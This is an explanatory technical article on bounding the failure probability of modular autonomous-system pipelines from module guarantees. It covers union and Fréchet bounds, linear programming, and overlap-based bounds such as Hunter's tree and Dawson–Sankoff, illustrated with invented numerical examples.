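# Combining module failure probabilities with union bounds, Fréchet bounds, copulas and Bayesian networks

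## How module failures combine into a system failure

Many autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots, run separate software modules one after another. A perception module estimates the surroundings from sensor readings. A planning module uses that estimate to choose a path or manoeuvre, and a control module converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) describes this order, with estimation before decision-making, as the usual design. Some pipelines have more stages. The one in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) has a prediction module between perception and planning, which forecasts how others will move.

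One practical reason to test modules separately is that any change to one part invalidates earlier tests of the whole, and developers retrain learned modules often. Separate tests give a failure rate for each module, but the vehicle's failure rate also depends on whether the modules tend to fail in the same runs, where a run is one trip or one simulated episode from start to end. Aerospace engineers have dealt with versions of this problem for decades. The foreword to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns of severe accidents caused by several frequent and nearly harmless events occurring together.

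### The loop that connects the modules

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write such a system as four equations, which repeat at every time step $t$:

$$x(t+1)=f(x(t),u(t)),\quad y(t)=g(x(t),v(t)),\quad z(t)=h(y(t)),\quad u(t)=c(z(t)).$$

Here $x$ is the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, $y$ is the raw sensor reading, $v$ is the sensor noise, $z$ is the perception output, and $u$ is the control command. In this simplified model, $z$ is a single bit, such as obstacle or no obstacle. Any planner sits between $h$ and $c$.

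An error in $h$ passes into $c$ within the same step, because $c$ has no other input. The resulting command changes the next state through $f$, which changes the next sensor reading. A missed detection can therefore put the vehicle where later detections are harder too. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) identifies failed detections as a crucial uncertainty because they can severely impair the safety of the control that depends on them.

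### What a module guarantee states

A module fails when it violates its specification. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple set of specifications for automatic emergency braking. The perception system must measure the distance to the car in front to within a stated error. The control system must command full braking whenever that measured distance falls below a danger threshold. The actuator must slow the car by a given amount under full braking. A machine-checked proof shows that a vehicle that meets all three specifications keeps its distance from the car ahead.

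Learned modules rarely come with such specifications, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) supplies them as "perception contracts". A contract assigns to each true state a set of outputs that perception may return there. These sets must include the real module's outputs over at least some part of the environment.

A single violation at any moment makes the whole run a failure. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) scores each simulated run with a single number, which falls below zero if the run violates the specification. Similarly, *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* (2022) counts a plan as failed if at least one of its step-by-step constraints fails. A longer run has more chances to fail, so a bound per ten-second manoeuvre is a much weaker guarantee than the same bound per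 hour.

People also disagree about what should count as a violation. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) asks whether a sensor has failed if it misses an object a mile away or detects an object in only 59 of 60 frames, and argues that only failures that could lead to a safety incident matter. This narrower definition lowers the module's failure rate and can also change how often two modules fail together.

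The wording of a specification also affects how many module failures are counted. Vin and colleagues use contracts of the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". A controller that brakes correctly for a wrong distance meets such a contract, so only perception has committed a violation. If the control specification required braking for the real distance, the same run would contain two violations. Anyone who combines module failure probabilities has to know which kind of specification each one is based on.

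A module guarantee is a stated upper bound on the probability that the module violates its specification in one run. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) gives one for a robot that navigates with learned perception. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the robot never mistakes an obstacle for free space at any time step in a new environment, so $\epsilon$ bounds its failure probability. This bound rests on a finite sample of calibration environments, and with probability $\delta$ the sample yields a false bound. The calibration procedure therefore has confidence level $1-\delta$.

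Guarantees also hold only under certain conditions. In the emergency-braking example, the laser sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy only when there is no rain or snow, and the radar's manufacturer does so only when the car ahead is wide enough.

### From separate probabilities to a joint one

Write $A$ for the event that one module fails in a run and $B$ for the event that another does. The marginal failure probability $P(A)$ is the probability that the first module fails, whatever the second does. The joint failure probability $P(A\cap B)$, or overlap, is the probability that both fail in the same run. The failures are independent if

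$$P(A\cap B)=P(A)\,P(B),$$

or, put differently, if learning that one module has failed leaves the other's failure probability where it was. For three or more modules, full independence requires this product rule for every group of them. When it fails for a pair, the difference is the covariance of the two failures: positive if they coincide more often than chance would produce, negative if less often.

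The effect of overlapping module failures depends on how the modules are connected. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes a series arrangement, which fails if any component fails, from a parallel (redundant) arrangement, which fails only if all components fail. Voting schemes, such as those that need two of three components to pass, lie in between.

A perception, planning and control pipeline is a series system, except that a module can violate its specification without making the run unsafe. For example, misjudging the distance to a car in another lane may do no harm. If the module specifications together imply safety, as in the braking example, then every unsafe run contains at least one module violation. The probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most the probability of at least one violation, which most combination methods try to bound.

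### Two invented examples

Two examples with made-up numbers will carry the arithmetic from here on. They describe no real vehicle.

In the series example, the probability of failure in a run is 0.010 for perception, 0.004 for planning and 0.001 for control. Perception and planning fail together with probability 0.003, perception and control with 0.0005, planning and control with 0.0004, and all three with 0.0003. Each pair's probability includes the runs in which all three fail. If the counts over 10,000 runs exactly match their expected values, the failed runs divide among the separate regions of a Venn diagram as follows.

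| Modules that fail | Runs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Perception only | 68 |
| Planning only | 9 |
| Control only | 4 |
| Perception and planning, not control | 27 |
| Perception and control, not planning | 2 |
| Planning and control, not perception | 1 |
| All three | 3 |
| **At least one** | **114** |

The true probability of at least one failure is therefore 0.0114. The failures are far from independent, because planning fails in 30 of the 100 runs in which perception fails, compared with 40 of all 10,000 runs.

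The number of failed runs depends on how the modules' failures overlap, even with the three marginals fixed at 100, 40 and 10 failures in 10,000 runs. If no two modules fail in the same run, 150 runs fail. If every planning and control failure occurs in a run where perception also fails, only 100 do. Independence gives a little over 149. The same three module test records are therefore consistent with a system that fails in 1.0% of runs or in 1.5%, and further testing of each module alone cannot show which.

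The redundant example has two obstacle-detection channels. A demand is an occasion when an obstacle is present and the channels must report it, and each channel fails with probability 0.0001 per demand. The example deliberately leaves open how often both fail on the same demand. Over 100 million demands, each channel misses 10,000 obstacles on average. Both would miss the same obstacle about once if their failures were independent, and 10,000 times if they always failed together. These two cases differ by a factor of 10,000, whereas dependence could change the answer in the series example by a factor of at most 1.5.

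### Why learned modules tend to fail together

Designers of redundant hardware have long worried about shared weaknesses. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *System Safety Assessment Course* (2008), written for aviation, points out that the simple theory of multi-channel failure assumes independent channels, whereas most real multi-channel systems contain similar components that fail in similar ways. Learned modules can also share weaknesses because they use the same inputs or training data, or because they perform poorly on the same scenes.

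Shared inputs are the most obvious way for module failures to combine into a system failure. A self-driving car may use a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (a laser scanner), and the software that merges their readings often assumes that the three degrade independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that violate this assumption. Frozen frames and delays corrupt the data before it is merged. Calibration faults shift the positions that the sensors report relative to one another, while each sensor still appears healthy. The list alone does not show how often these faults occur.

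It is harder to give redundant modules separate training data than separate hardware. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and, separately, everyday objects in photographs, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. With the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Disjoint training sets lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65 but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Changing the architecture or the random starting point barely affected the correlation. Giving the networks different projections of three-dimensional digits, to simulate different sensors, reduced it more, but the errors were still far from independent.

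For two channels with the same small failure probability $p$ and error correlation $\rho$, Gottschalk and colleagues approximate the joint failure probability as $\rho p + p^2$. In the redundant example, a correlation of 0.6 would make it about 0.00006, some 6,000 times what it would be if the channels failed independently. This is only an indication of scale, because their networks misclassified roughly a tenth of the letters and a third of the photographs, and a correlation measured at such high error rates may not carry over to failures that occur once in 10,000 demands.

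Language models, which some robots and software agents now use for planning and review, show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, so better modules may not be more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three different companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. The paper offers overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible explanations.

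*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random error from systematic error. A single model's repeated answers varied independently around its average for each question, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that discount extreme values. Averaging repeated answers from one model therefore reduces its random error but not the error it shares with other models.

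Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent hands its work to another, varying whether the agents shared a model or a vendor, and scored the results by fixed rules. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures, but choosing that model from another vendor gave no significant further reduction. These agents failed often (same-model workers in a related test passed only 61% of the time), so the 90% figure is weak evidence about rare failures in a vehicle. The result still makes independence a poor default assumption for two modules built on the same model.

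Hard scenes make module failures dependent even when the modules share no code or data. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, examined a network that helps aircraft follow a taxiway's centreline. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. In their model of the whole loop, the worst-case probability of straying too far from the centreline was 0.030 over two bright stretches and 0.551 over two dark ones, from the same nominal start. Darkness would also degrade a second camera-based module in the same runs. A single condition can also affect different stages of the pipeline. In a drone example from Vin and colleagues, strong wind degrades both the position estimates and the drone's ability to follow commands.

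*The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, bounds the misperception rate at $1.15\times10^{-5}$ in ordinary scenes and $2.06\times10^{-3}$ in crowds. Crowds make up at most 4.3% of the exposure but contribute almost nine tenths of the combined rate of $9.98\times10^{-5}$. Suppose, for illustration, that two detectors fail at exactly these rates, independently within each kind of scene. Both would then miss with probability of about $1.8\times10^{-7}$, some eighteen times the product of their overall rates, even though neither influences the other.

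Engineers can turn module guarantees into a figure for the system in five ways. The first assumes nothing about dependence and works from the marginal probabilities alone, using the union bound or Fréchet bounds. The second measures how often module failures overlap. The third fits a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The fourth models the shared causes of failure in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables with conditional probabilities. The fifth bounds each module's failures only for runs in which the modules before it succeeded. The approaches differ on when independence is a safe assumption, how much a dependence model tightens the result, whether the available data are enough to estimate rare joint failures, and how much harm a wrong model does.

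## Summing the probabilities and assuming nothing about dependence

The most cautious way to combine module failure probabilities uses only the marginals, on the principle that a safety claim should rest on established facts. Independence is a claim about the system, and testing the modules separately provides no evidence for it.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system for use, bars assessors from assuming that safeguards fail independently unless they have evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues' definition of a certificate similarly requires it to state the assumptions behind its number and the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of components to which it applies.

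A result that assumes nothing about dependence holds however the module failures are related, but it gives the engineer a range of possible values for the system's failure probability instead of a single figure.

### Boole's inequality

Let $A_1,\dots,A_n$ be the events that modules 1 to $n$ fail in a run, and let $p_i=P(A_i)$. Boole's inequality, or the union bound, is

$$P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_n)\le p_1+\dots+p_n.$$

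The proof compares two numbers for each run. The first is the number of modules that fail. The second is 1 if at least one module fails and 0 if none do, so it never exceeds the first. Averaging over all runs preserves this inequality. The average of the second number is the probability of at least one failure. The average of the first is the sum of the marginals, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the quantities are related. The probability of at least one failure is therefore at most the sum of the marginals, however the failures depend on one another.

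In the series example, the sum is 0.015 but the true value is 0.0114, because the sum counts a run once for each module that fails. Of every 10,000 runs, 30 contain exactly two module failures and 3 contain three, so the sum counts 150 failed runs instead of 114, an excess of $30+2\times3=36$.

Module guarantees are upper bounds on failure probabilities, and the inequality works with these too. If module $i$ fails with probability at most $\epsilon_i$, then the probability that at least one module fails is at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_n$. A designer can also divide a system target of 0.015 among the modules in any shares that add up to it.

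The union bound assumes nothing about dependence, but each module's marginal failure probability must be correct for the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. If a team measures perception in city traffic and planning in a motorway simulator, the sum may not bound the failure rate in either setting. A planner's failure rate on perfect inputs is not its marginal failure probability in the vehicle, where it also receives perception errors.

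### The Fréchet bounds

Boole's inequality limits one probability from one side. The Fréchet bounds limit the probability that at least one module fails, and the probability that all of them fail, from both sides:

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;P(\text{at least one fails})\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_i p_i\Big),$$

$$\max\Big(0,\sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all fail})\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

If the least reliable module fails, at least one module has failed, which gives the lower limit in the first line. The upper limit there is Boole's inequality, capped at 1. If all modules fail, the most reliable one has failed too, which gives the upper limit in the second line. The lower limit in the second line comes from applying Boole's inequality to successes. The probability that at least one module succeeds is at most $\sum_i(1-p_i)=n-\sum_i p_i$, so the probability that all modules fail is at least $1-n+\sum_i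 p_i$.

For the series system, the first line gives the range already found by counting runs, 0.010 to 0.015. For the redundant system, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability between 0 and 0.0001.

The figure 0.010 is a lower limit on the system's failure probability only if perception actually fails that often. If 0.010 is only a guaranteed maximum, perception may fail less often, and the lower limit falls to zero. The upper limits of 0.015 and 0.0001, which are all a safety claim needs, still hold.

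A redundant system's failure probability is at most that of its most reliable channel, however many channels it has. Adding a third or fourth detector that also fails once in 10,000 demands leaves this upper limit at 0.0001.

### Why the marginals allow nothing tighter

A bound is sharp if some joint distribution with the given marginals reaches it. Two arrangements of arcs on a circle show that all four Fréchet bounds are sharp.

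Each run can be modeled as a point chosen uniformly at random on a circle of circumference 1, where module $i$ fails if the point lands in its arc of length $p_i$. Moving the arcs leaves each module's marginal failure probability at $p_i$ and changes the joint distribution only by changing how the arcs overlap.

If all the arcs start at the same place, the shorter ones lie inside the longer ones. At least one module fails when the point lands in the longest arc, and all of them fail when it lands in the shortest. This arrangement reaches the lower limit for "at least one fails" and the upper limit for "all fail".

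The arcs can also be laid end to end, continuing round the circle again if their total length $S$ is greater than 1. When $S$ is at most 1, the arcs do not overlap, and the probability that at least one module fails is $S$. When $S$ is greater than 1, the arcs cover the whole circle, and some module fails in every run. Each point is covered either $k$ or $k+1$ times, where $k$ is the whole-number part of $S$. All $n$ arcs can therefore share a point only if $S$ is greater than $n-1$, and the shared points then have a total length of $S-(n-1)$. This arrangement reaches the two remaining limits.

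The system's failure probability can also take any value between the limits. Choosing at random between the two arrangements before each run leaves the marginals unchanged, and the probability of choosing each arrangement determines where in the interval the result falls. In the series example, using the nested arrangement in 72% of runs gives 0.0114, the true figure. Justifying a narrower range than 0.010 to 0.015 therefore requires information beyond the marginals.

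The end-to-end arrangement, in which failures never overlap, is probably unrealistic for real perception and planning modules, because learned modules often fail on the same inputs. But a cautious assessor will want evidence of that overlap before lowering the summed failure probability.

### From Boole to Hailperin's linear program

In *The Laws of Thought* (1854), George Boole studied what the probabilities of individual events imply about the probability of a combination of them. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit him with the upper and lower limits on the probability that at least one event occurs, and credit Maurice Fréchet with showing that these limits are the tightest possible. Fréchet derived the inequalities explicitly in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). In 1951 he restated the problem using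 tables with fixed row and column totals. The table for two modules has four cells (both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, neither fails), and the modules' individual failure probabilities determine the totals but not the cells. Wassily Hoeffding published related work in 1940, which is why Bhardwaj and colleagues and many others call the limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin turned Boole's problem into a linear program, which is a search for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of the separate regions of a Venn diagram. With perception, planning and control numbered 1, 2 and 3, there are eight regions. Let $x_{12}$ be the probability that perception and planning fail but control does not, define the others in the same way, and let $x_0$ be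 the probability that nothing fails. The constraints for the series example are

$$x_1+x_{12}+x_{13}+x_{123}=0.010,$$
$$x_2+x_{12}+x_{23}+x_{123}=0.004,$$
$$x_3+x_{13}+x_{23}+x_{123}=0.001,$$

together with the requirements that all eight unknowns add up to 1 and that none is negative. The largest possible value of $1-x_0$ is 0.015 and the smallest is 0.010, in agreement with the Fréchet bounds.

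When only the marginals are known, these limits can be found without the program. The program is useful because the same constraints also work for any other logical combination of failures, as Kaski and colleagues note. Suppose that three obstacle detectors each miss with probability 0.0001 per demand, and that the system reports an obstacle when at least two of them detect it. The vote fails when two or more detectors miss. Each failed vote involves at least two misses, and the detectors together average 0.0003 misses per demand, so the vote fails with probability at most 0.00015. The probability reaches this bound if, for each of the three pairs, exactly those two detectors miss with probability 0.00005. Without any knowledge of dependence, the guarantee for the voting system is therefore worse than the guarantee for a single detector.

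Engineers can add further knowledge as constraints. R-universe's *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, a guide to a package for the statistical language R, describes a function that solves programs of this kind and accepts inequalities as well as exact values, which suits module guarantees because they are inequalities. Engineers can also add measured overlaps. However, the number of unknowns doubles with every module, and Kaski and colleagues prove that finding the exact limits from marginals and pairwise overlaps is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

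### Two engineering rules

Car and aircraft manufacturers buy subsystems from suppliers and have to predict how reliable the assembled product will be. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) presents a theory of contracts for this purpose. Each contract has an assumption and a guarantee, and treats some of the component's inputs as random, with a stated distribution. A component satisfies the contract with level $\beta$ if, with probability at least $\beta$ over the random inputs, it keeps the guarantee whatever the remaining inputs are. For example, a manufacturer could ask a supplier for a component that meets its contract in 90% of runs.

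Under their composition theorem, if two components satisfy their contracts with levels $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, together they satisfy the combined contract with level $\beta_1\beta_2$, so two components at 0.90 give 0.81. The theorem applies only when the two contracts share no random inputs and neither component controls the other's random inputs. Composition is defined so that the combined contract treats the two sets of random inputs as independent, which is why the levels multiply.

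These conditions exclude much of what happens in an autonomous vehicle. If the weather is a random input for both components, the combined contract is undefined. A planner's contract also cannot treat obstacle positions as random when the perception component in the same assembly produces them. Delahaye and Caillaud handle the second case with a "wrapper", a small component that switches the planner's input between a random source and perception's real output.

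Boole's inequality assumes nothing about dependence, so it holds even when the components share the same weather. If each level is correct for its own component, the two components violate their guarantees with probabilities of at most $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$, so both meet them with probability at least $\beta_1+\beta_2-1$. For two components at 0.90, this bound is 0.80, which is 0.01 less than the product of the two levels.

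Srivastava makes the Fréchet bounds the default for deployment controls, the safeguards that surround an AI system, such as a human approval step or an automatic monitor. Two controls are redundant if harm gets through only when both fail. For redundant controls, Srivastava tells assessors to use the Fréchet interval "unless independence is demonstrated". In the worked example, the controls fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, so the probability that both fail is between 0 and 0.1, whereas independence would give 0.02. An assessor who wants to use 0.02 must first run a test with both controls degraded.

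Such a test can show that a fault in one control weakens the other, but a few forced faults cannot show how often both fail in ordinary use. The framework is a specification by a single author, who says nobody has validated it empirically. It is an example of how to write the cautious rule, but provides no evidence that following the rule leads to better decisions.

### When the guaranteed success probability is zero

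Critics of the method argue that its guarantees can be worthless. Let $q_i=1-p_i$ be the reliability of module $i$ in a series of $m$ modules. By Boole's inequality, all of them succeed with probability at least

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i q_i-(m-1)\Big).$$

If the average reliability is $\bar q$, the sum is $m\bar q$, and the guaranteed success probability is zero whenever $\bar q\le 1-1/m$. This threshold rises with the number of modules, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of four modules with reliability 0.75, for which the formula gives $3-3=0$, a number they call "right and useless". On the circle, four failure arcs of a quarter each cover every point, so exactly one module fails in every run. If the failures were independent, the success probability would be about 0.32.

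Current language-model agents can easily fall below the threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested same-model agents that had a 61% pass rate. If a task needed three of these agents to succeed in sequence, the guaranteed probability of success would be zero, because three times 0.61 is 1.83, which is less than 2.

Defenders reply that a guarantee of zero is not a prediction that the system will always fail. The full interval for the four modules runs from 0 to 0.75 because separate tests cannot distinguish a system that never succeeds from one that succeeds in three runs out of four. Assuming independence would replace the interval with 0.32 but would add no evidence. A team that wants a better guarantee has to run the modules together and measure how often they fail in the same runs. The linear program can then use these measurements.

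The problem nearly disappears when failures are rare and the sum includes few events. In the series example, the average reliability is 0.995, well above the threshold of 0.667 for three modules. The guaranteed success probability is 0.985, and assuming independence would raise it by less than 0.0001. The sum grows quickly if the bounds apply to single time steps. If the bound is 0.0001 per step and the software takes ten steps a second, the sum reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving. Module guarantees that cover a whole run avoid adding up the steps.

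In a redundant system, the ratio of the Fréchet upper limit to the independence estimate grows as failures become rarer. For two channels that each fail with probability $p$, the limit on joint failure is $p$ and independence gives $p^2$, so the ratio is $1/p$. If an engineer adds a second obstacle detector to reduce misses from one in ten thousand demands to one in a hundred million, separate tests of the two detectors do not support any of that reduction. For learned detectors, though, the upper limit may be closer than $p^2$ to the true joint failure probability. At the error correlation of 0.6 used earlier as an illustration, the limit is less than twice that probability.

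## Measuring overlaps to tighten the sum

A team can run its modules together, record which ones fail in the same run, and use these overlaps to remove some of the repeated counting in the sum of the marginals. The resulting bounds hold for every joint distribution consistent with the marginals and the measured overlaps, so they need no further assumptions about dependence.

Let $q_{ij}$ be the overlap of modules $i$ and $j$, $S_1$ the sum of the marginals, and $S_2$ the sum of $q_{ij}$ over all pairs. In the series example, $S_1=0.015$ and $S_2=0.003+0.0005+0.0004=0.0039$.

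For two modules, one overlap settles the question. Perception fails in 100 of 10,000 runs, planning in 40, and both in 30, so at least one of them fails in $100+40-30=110$. For more modules, the exact formula is inclusion-exclusion:

$$P(\text{at least one fails})=S_1-S_2+S_3-S_4+\dots,$$

where $S_3$ is the sum of the overlaps over all groups of three, and so on. The signs alternate because each term corrects the one before it. If all three modules fail in a run, $S_1$ counts the run three times, $S_2$ removes it three times and $S_3$ restores it once. The series example gives $0.015-0.0039+0.0003=0.0114$, the true value.

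Inclusion-exclusion needs the overlap of every group of modules, but larger groups fail together so rarely that few teams can measure their overlaps. Most practical methods therefore use only the overlaps between pairs.

### Why subtracting every pair is unsafe

In 1936 Carlo Emilio Bonferroni published inequalities showing that stopping the inclusion–exclusion formula early gives a bound on the true probability. The result is an upper bound if the last term kept has a plus sign and a lower bound if it has a minus sign. So $S_1$ is an upper bound, $S_1-S_2$ is a lower bound, and $S_1-S_2+S_3$ is an upper bound.

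The lower bound $S_1-S_2$ follows from counting the failures in each run. A run in which $j$ modules fail adds $j$ to the first sum and $j(j-1)/2$, the number of failing pairs, to the second. The difference is 1 for one failure, 1 for two, 0 for three and $-2$ for four. It never exceeds 1, and it is 0 when nothing fails, so its average over all runs cannot exceed the probability of at least one failure.

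With two modules, $S_1-S_2$ is the exact system failure probability, but with three or more it is only a lower bound. In the series example it gives 0.0111, below the true 0.0114, so reporting it as an upper bound would be a false safety claim. The error can be much larger. If three modules each fail with probability $p$ and always in the same runs, then $S_1-S_2=3p-3p=0$, although the system fails with probability $p$.

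Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calls this extension natural but invalid. The August 2026 preprint concerns software agents that handle network traffic in stages, for example by classifying an attack and then identifying the variant. Li calculates that if the stages have equal failure probabilities adding up to 0.10, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.298 (the average in Li's experiments), $S_1-S_2$ falls below zero at eight stages. Anyone who read it as an upper bound would then conclude that the pipeline never fails.

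### Hunter's tree

An upper bound can subtract some of the overlaps, and Hunter (1976), in *An upper bound for the probability of a union*, used graph theory to work out which. Draw a point for each module and a line for each pair. A spanning tree is a set of lines that connects all the points without forming a loop, so for $n$ modules it has $n-1$ lines. For any spanning tree $T$,

$$P(\text{at least one fails})\;\le\;S_1-\sum_{(i,j)\in T}q_{ij}.$$

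The proof again considers one run at a time. If $j \ge 1$ modules fail in a run, the run adds $j$ to $S_1$, and the subtraction removes 1 for each line of the tree that joins two failing modules. Because a tree has no loops, at most $j-1$ of its lines can join the $j$ failing modules. Every failed run therefore contributes at least 1, so the average over all runs is at least the probability of failure.

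Li's proof builds up the failed runs one module at a time, which makes it easier to see where the bound is loose. Of 10,000 runs in the series example, perception fails in 100. Planning adds the runs in which it fails and perception does not, which is $40-30=10$. Control adds at most the runs in which it fails and perception does not, which is $10-5=5$. The total is 115 runs, or

$$0.015-0.003-0.0005=0.0115.$$

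The true figure is 114, because planning has already failed in one of the five runs attributed to control.

This tree joins perception to each of the other two modules. The tree without the perception–control pair gives 0.0116, and the tree without the perception–planning pair gives 0.0141. All three are valid upper bounds, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest one. Hunter finds it with Joseph Kruskal's 1956 algorithm, which takes the pairs in order from largest overlap to smallest and accepts each one unless it would close a loop. Ten modules have 100 million spanning trees but only 45 pairs to sort. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information*, describe the tree from this procedure as sub-optimal. This is wrong, because Kruskal's algorithm always finds a tree with the largest total overlap.

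Keith Worsley published the bound again in 1982, and many people call it the Hunter–Worsley bound. An earlier bound by Eustratios Kounias (1968) is a special case that allows only trees in which one module is joined directly to all the others. The best tree in the series example has this shape, with perception at the centre.

Because the bound subtracts overlaps, an overlap estimate that is too high makes the claim unsafe. Li therefore uses an upper limit for each marginal and a lower confidence limit for each overlap. A team with no evidence about a pair can set that overlap to zero. If every overlap is zero, the bound equals the plain sum. Li also proves that the team may choose its tree after seeing the data, provided its confidence statement covers all the pairs at once.

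A measured overlap also depends on how the team defines failure. In Li's first design, the second stage's label was a renaming of the first stage's label in all 20,958 audited samples, so failure in the first stage always meant failure in the second, and the measured correlation was close to 1. When Li gave the second stage a separate classification task, the average correlation dropped to 0.30. Subtracting the overlap is valid in both designs, but the first gives no evidence about pipelines whose stages do different jobs. Li's experiments also have only two stages, so the tree is a single line. The proof covers longer pipelines, but the preprint doesn't test how much the bound helps on real ones.

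### When only the totals are available

Some logs record how many modules failed in each run but not which ones. Such a log fixes $S_1$ and $S_2$ without revealing any individual overlap. Donald Dawson and David Sankoff found the best lower bound for this case in 1967. Let $k$ be 1 plus the whole-number part of $2S_2/S_1$. Then

$$P(\text{at least one fails})\;\ge\;\frac{2S_1}{k+1}-\frac{2S_2}{k(k+1)}.$$

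To see why, take a run with $j$ failures and work out its contribution to the right-hand side. The contribution falls short of 1 by

$$\frac{(j-k)(j-k-1)}{k(k+1)}.$$

The numerator is a product of two consecutive whole numbers, so it is never negative. A failed run therefore contributes at most 1, and a run without failures contributes 0. The inequality holds for any positive whole number $k$, and choosing $k$ by the rule gives the highest bound.

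In the series example, $2S_2/S_1=0.52$, so $k=1$ and the formula reduces to $S_1-S_2=0.0111$. For three modules that always fail together, $2S_2/S_1=2$, so $k=3$ and the bound is $6p/4-6p/12=p$, which is exact. Yang and colleagues construct events that reach the bound, which proves that no better lower bound is possible from $S_1$ and $S_2$ alone.

They also derive an upper bound that needs only the totals:

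$$P(\text{at least one fails})\;\le\;S_1-\frac{2S_2}{n}.$$

For the series example this gives $0.015-0.0078/3=0.0124$. This bound is never tighter than Hunter's, which subtracts the largest total overlap of any tree joining the modules. There are $n$ trees that join one central module to all the others, and together they include every pair twice, so their average total overlap is $2S_2/n$. The largest total is at least that average.

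A safety claim relies on the upper bound, but the lower bound can save testing effort. If the target for the series example were 0.011, a lower bound of 0.0111 would show that the system misses it. Further measurement of the overlaps could not help, and the engineers would have to improve a module. The lower bound requires lower limits on the marginals and upper limits on the overlaps, the reverse of what the upper bound requires.

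The lower bound can be noticeably below the exact probability when failures are common. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000), in *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events*, compared the two for four made-up systems of six or seven events. The exact probability that at least one event occurs ranged from 0.67 to 0.97, and the bound was 0.059 to 0.096 too low. Their own bound uses each event's probability and the sum of the probabilities of its overlaps with the other events. It is never worse, and it reduced the shortfall to between 0.051 and 0.078.

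### Solving for every joint pattern

All these formulas are shortcuts for Hailperin's linear program, whose unknowns are the probabilities of the $2^m$ joint patterns of success and failure of $m$ modules. Each measured overlap adds a constraint. In the series example the new constraints are

$$x_{12}+x_{123}=0.003,\quad x_{13}+x_{123}=0.0005,\quad x_{23}+x_{123}=0.0004.$$

Once the marginals and pairwise overlaps are known, the only unknown is $x_{123}$, the probability that all three modules fail. It lies between 0 and 0.0004, the smallest pairwise overlap. The probability of at least one failure is $0.0111+x_{123}$, so it lies between 0.0111 and 0.0115.

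| What the team has measured | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| Totals $S_1$ and $S_2$ | 0.0111 | 0.0124 |
| Marginals and every pair's overlap | 0.0111 | 0.0115 |
| Marginals, pairs and the triple overlap | 0.0114 | 0.0114 |

Li proves that for any three modules, the program's upper limit equals Hunter's bound, capped at 1. Improving on that bound therefore requires measuring the triple overlap or adding an assumption.

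The range can be much wider when failures are common. Li gives two cases, each with three interchangeable stages. Each stage fails half the time, and every pair fails together with probability 0.27.

| Number of stages that fail | Probability in case A | Probability in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| One | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0 |
| Three | 0.04 | 0.27 |

At least one stage fails with probability 0.73 in case A and 0.96 in case B. Independence would give 0.875. A team that tested the stages only in pairs could not tell the two cases apart, however many tests it ran. These are the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with the pairwise results, since the Dawson–Sankoff lower bound is exactly 0.73 and Hunter's upper bound is exactly 0.96.

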